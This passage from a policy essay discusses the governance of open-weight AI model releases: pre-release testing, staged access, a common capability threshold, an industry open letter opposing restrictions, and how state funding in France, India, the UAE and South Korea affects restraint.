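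Even if Chinese releases continue, developers can use one another's releases to excuse their own. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call OpenAI's standard a "moving target". Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. If six developers each publish a model 3 points better than the last, and each considers 3 points negligible, the best public model improves by 18 points without anyone deciding that an 18-point gain is acceptable. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a certain date, would show the total gain.

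If a stronger open model already exists, neither attackers nor defenders gain much from a new model's abilities. A developer that defends its release on these grounds can still point to the model's support for a neglected language, or to customers who would rather not use a Chinese model. But it cannot easily claim that the model gives defenders powerful new abilities and gives attackers nothing.

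### Testing, delay and a common threshold

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose levels of release in which only verified users might get the weights of the most capable models, and only for approved purposes. They also want better protection outside the model, such as stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order. Such protection would help against misuse of any model, including those already public.

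Outside testing before release would be the easiest of these changes to introduce. The testers would need a copy retrained to comply with harmful requests, and enough time to use it. They would also need to test the version the developer will publish. This was a problem with Large 4, because Mistral kept training it after the preview opened.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can prepare. A developer could create a similar period by giving its model to vetted defenders first and publishing the weights some months later. But if open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, a six-month delay could leave the developer with an outdated product. The delay would also achieve little if a competitor published a similar model in the meantime.

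A common threshold would deal with that problem, because every developer would have to stop at the same level of capability. *Beyond the Binary*, an earlier report by the same three researchers, found no such standard in 2025, so one company could publish a model that another considered too dangerous. Agreement would be hard to reach because it would need to include the Chinese developers. A limit that applied only in Europe or South Korea would mostly hold back developers who are already behind.

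### The open-weights letter

Supporters of open weights set out their objections in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. Mistral is an odd signatory because it is a French national champion, and the signatories ask American policymakers to help the United States lead in open AI. But it shares the others' interest in keeping open models legal, and several of them are its business partners.

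The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of a released model, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that one failure affects many people if a few companies supply everyone. The signatories ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" that would push development abroad, and to fund shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods.

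Much of this is compatible with the proposals for testing, since the letter's signatories also favour rigorous evaluation and red-teaming. They disagree with Özcan and colleagues mainly about what should happen after a worrying result. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Özcan and colleagues want to decide before release whether a model is safe enough.

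Nobody can recall published weights, so evidence of harm that arrives after a release can only inform later releases. Waiting for such evidence is reasonable for most products because their makers can recall them. The signatories are right that a restriction based on speculation could do a lot of damage for no benefit. But they do not name a level of capability at which a restriction would no longer be premature, so it is hard to tell whether they object to setting a threshold too low or to any threshold.

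The signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Mistral sells services around its own. The point about relying on a few suppliers is still a good one, and the experience of Anthropic's foreign customers in June supports it.

### Who could stop a release

*Beyond the Binary* assigns the work to three groups. Developers and their funders build the models, safety institutes and other experts evaluate them, and governments enforce the rules. In the five countries, the state often funds or develops models as well as enforcing the rules, and it may also be a customer.

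The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's safety duties for models like Large 4, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission set up, bought shares in Mistral a month before the preview. A private firm manages the fund, which puts some distance between the Commission and the investment. In India, the ministry that pays for Sarvam's computing time also arranges to become a shareholder, and the armed forces have signed an agreement with the company. Abu Dhabi's government backs both the TII and the university that makes K2 Horizon.

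There are good reasons to expect state backing to weaken restraint about releasing models. Officials who have spent public money on a national model want to announce a success, and a cancelled release looks like a failure. An army or cyber agency that buys from the developer may want the same abilities that make publication risky. Governments also shield national developers from regulation, as France did when it resisted binding duties for Mistral in 2023. This can happen without bad faith, since an official in Seoul choosing between a stronger model and a safer one works from a scoring table that gives most of the points to performance.

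A state that funds AI developers can arguably set conditions without passing a law. South Korea has done this, getting LG to allow commercial use of its models and removing Naver Cloud from its programme for using foreign weights. It could enforce a rule about cyberattacks in the same way. India pays its developers by milestone and could make a safety test one of them. The UAE government could probably tell its institutes not to publish their weights. The American government had no such leverage over Anthropic and used an export order that cut off every customer.

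State influence over model releases is weakest in France, where Mistral's Large 4 has made the question of control most urgent. The French state holds a small stake in Mistral but cannot block its decisions, and the company does not depend on grants. Public contracts give the state some influence, but Mistral would keep most of its other customers if it lost them. The remaining check is the European Commission, which can demand evidence of safety before a release but cannot undo one.

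Where a government does have power over a release, it matters who holds that power. AISI could publish unflattering results about GLM-5.2 because Britain had not paid for the model and had no stake in its success. South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, which could test the last two models in the national competition before their developers publish them. The ministry would have to give the institute the power to delay a release and accept any delay it imposed.
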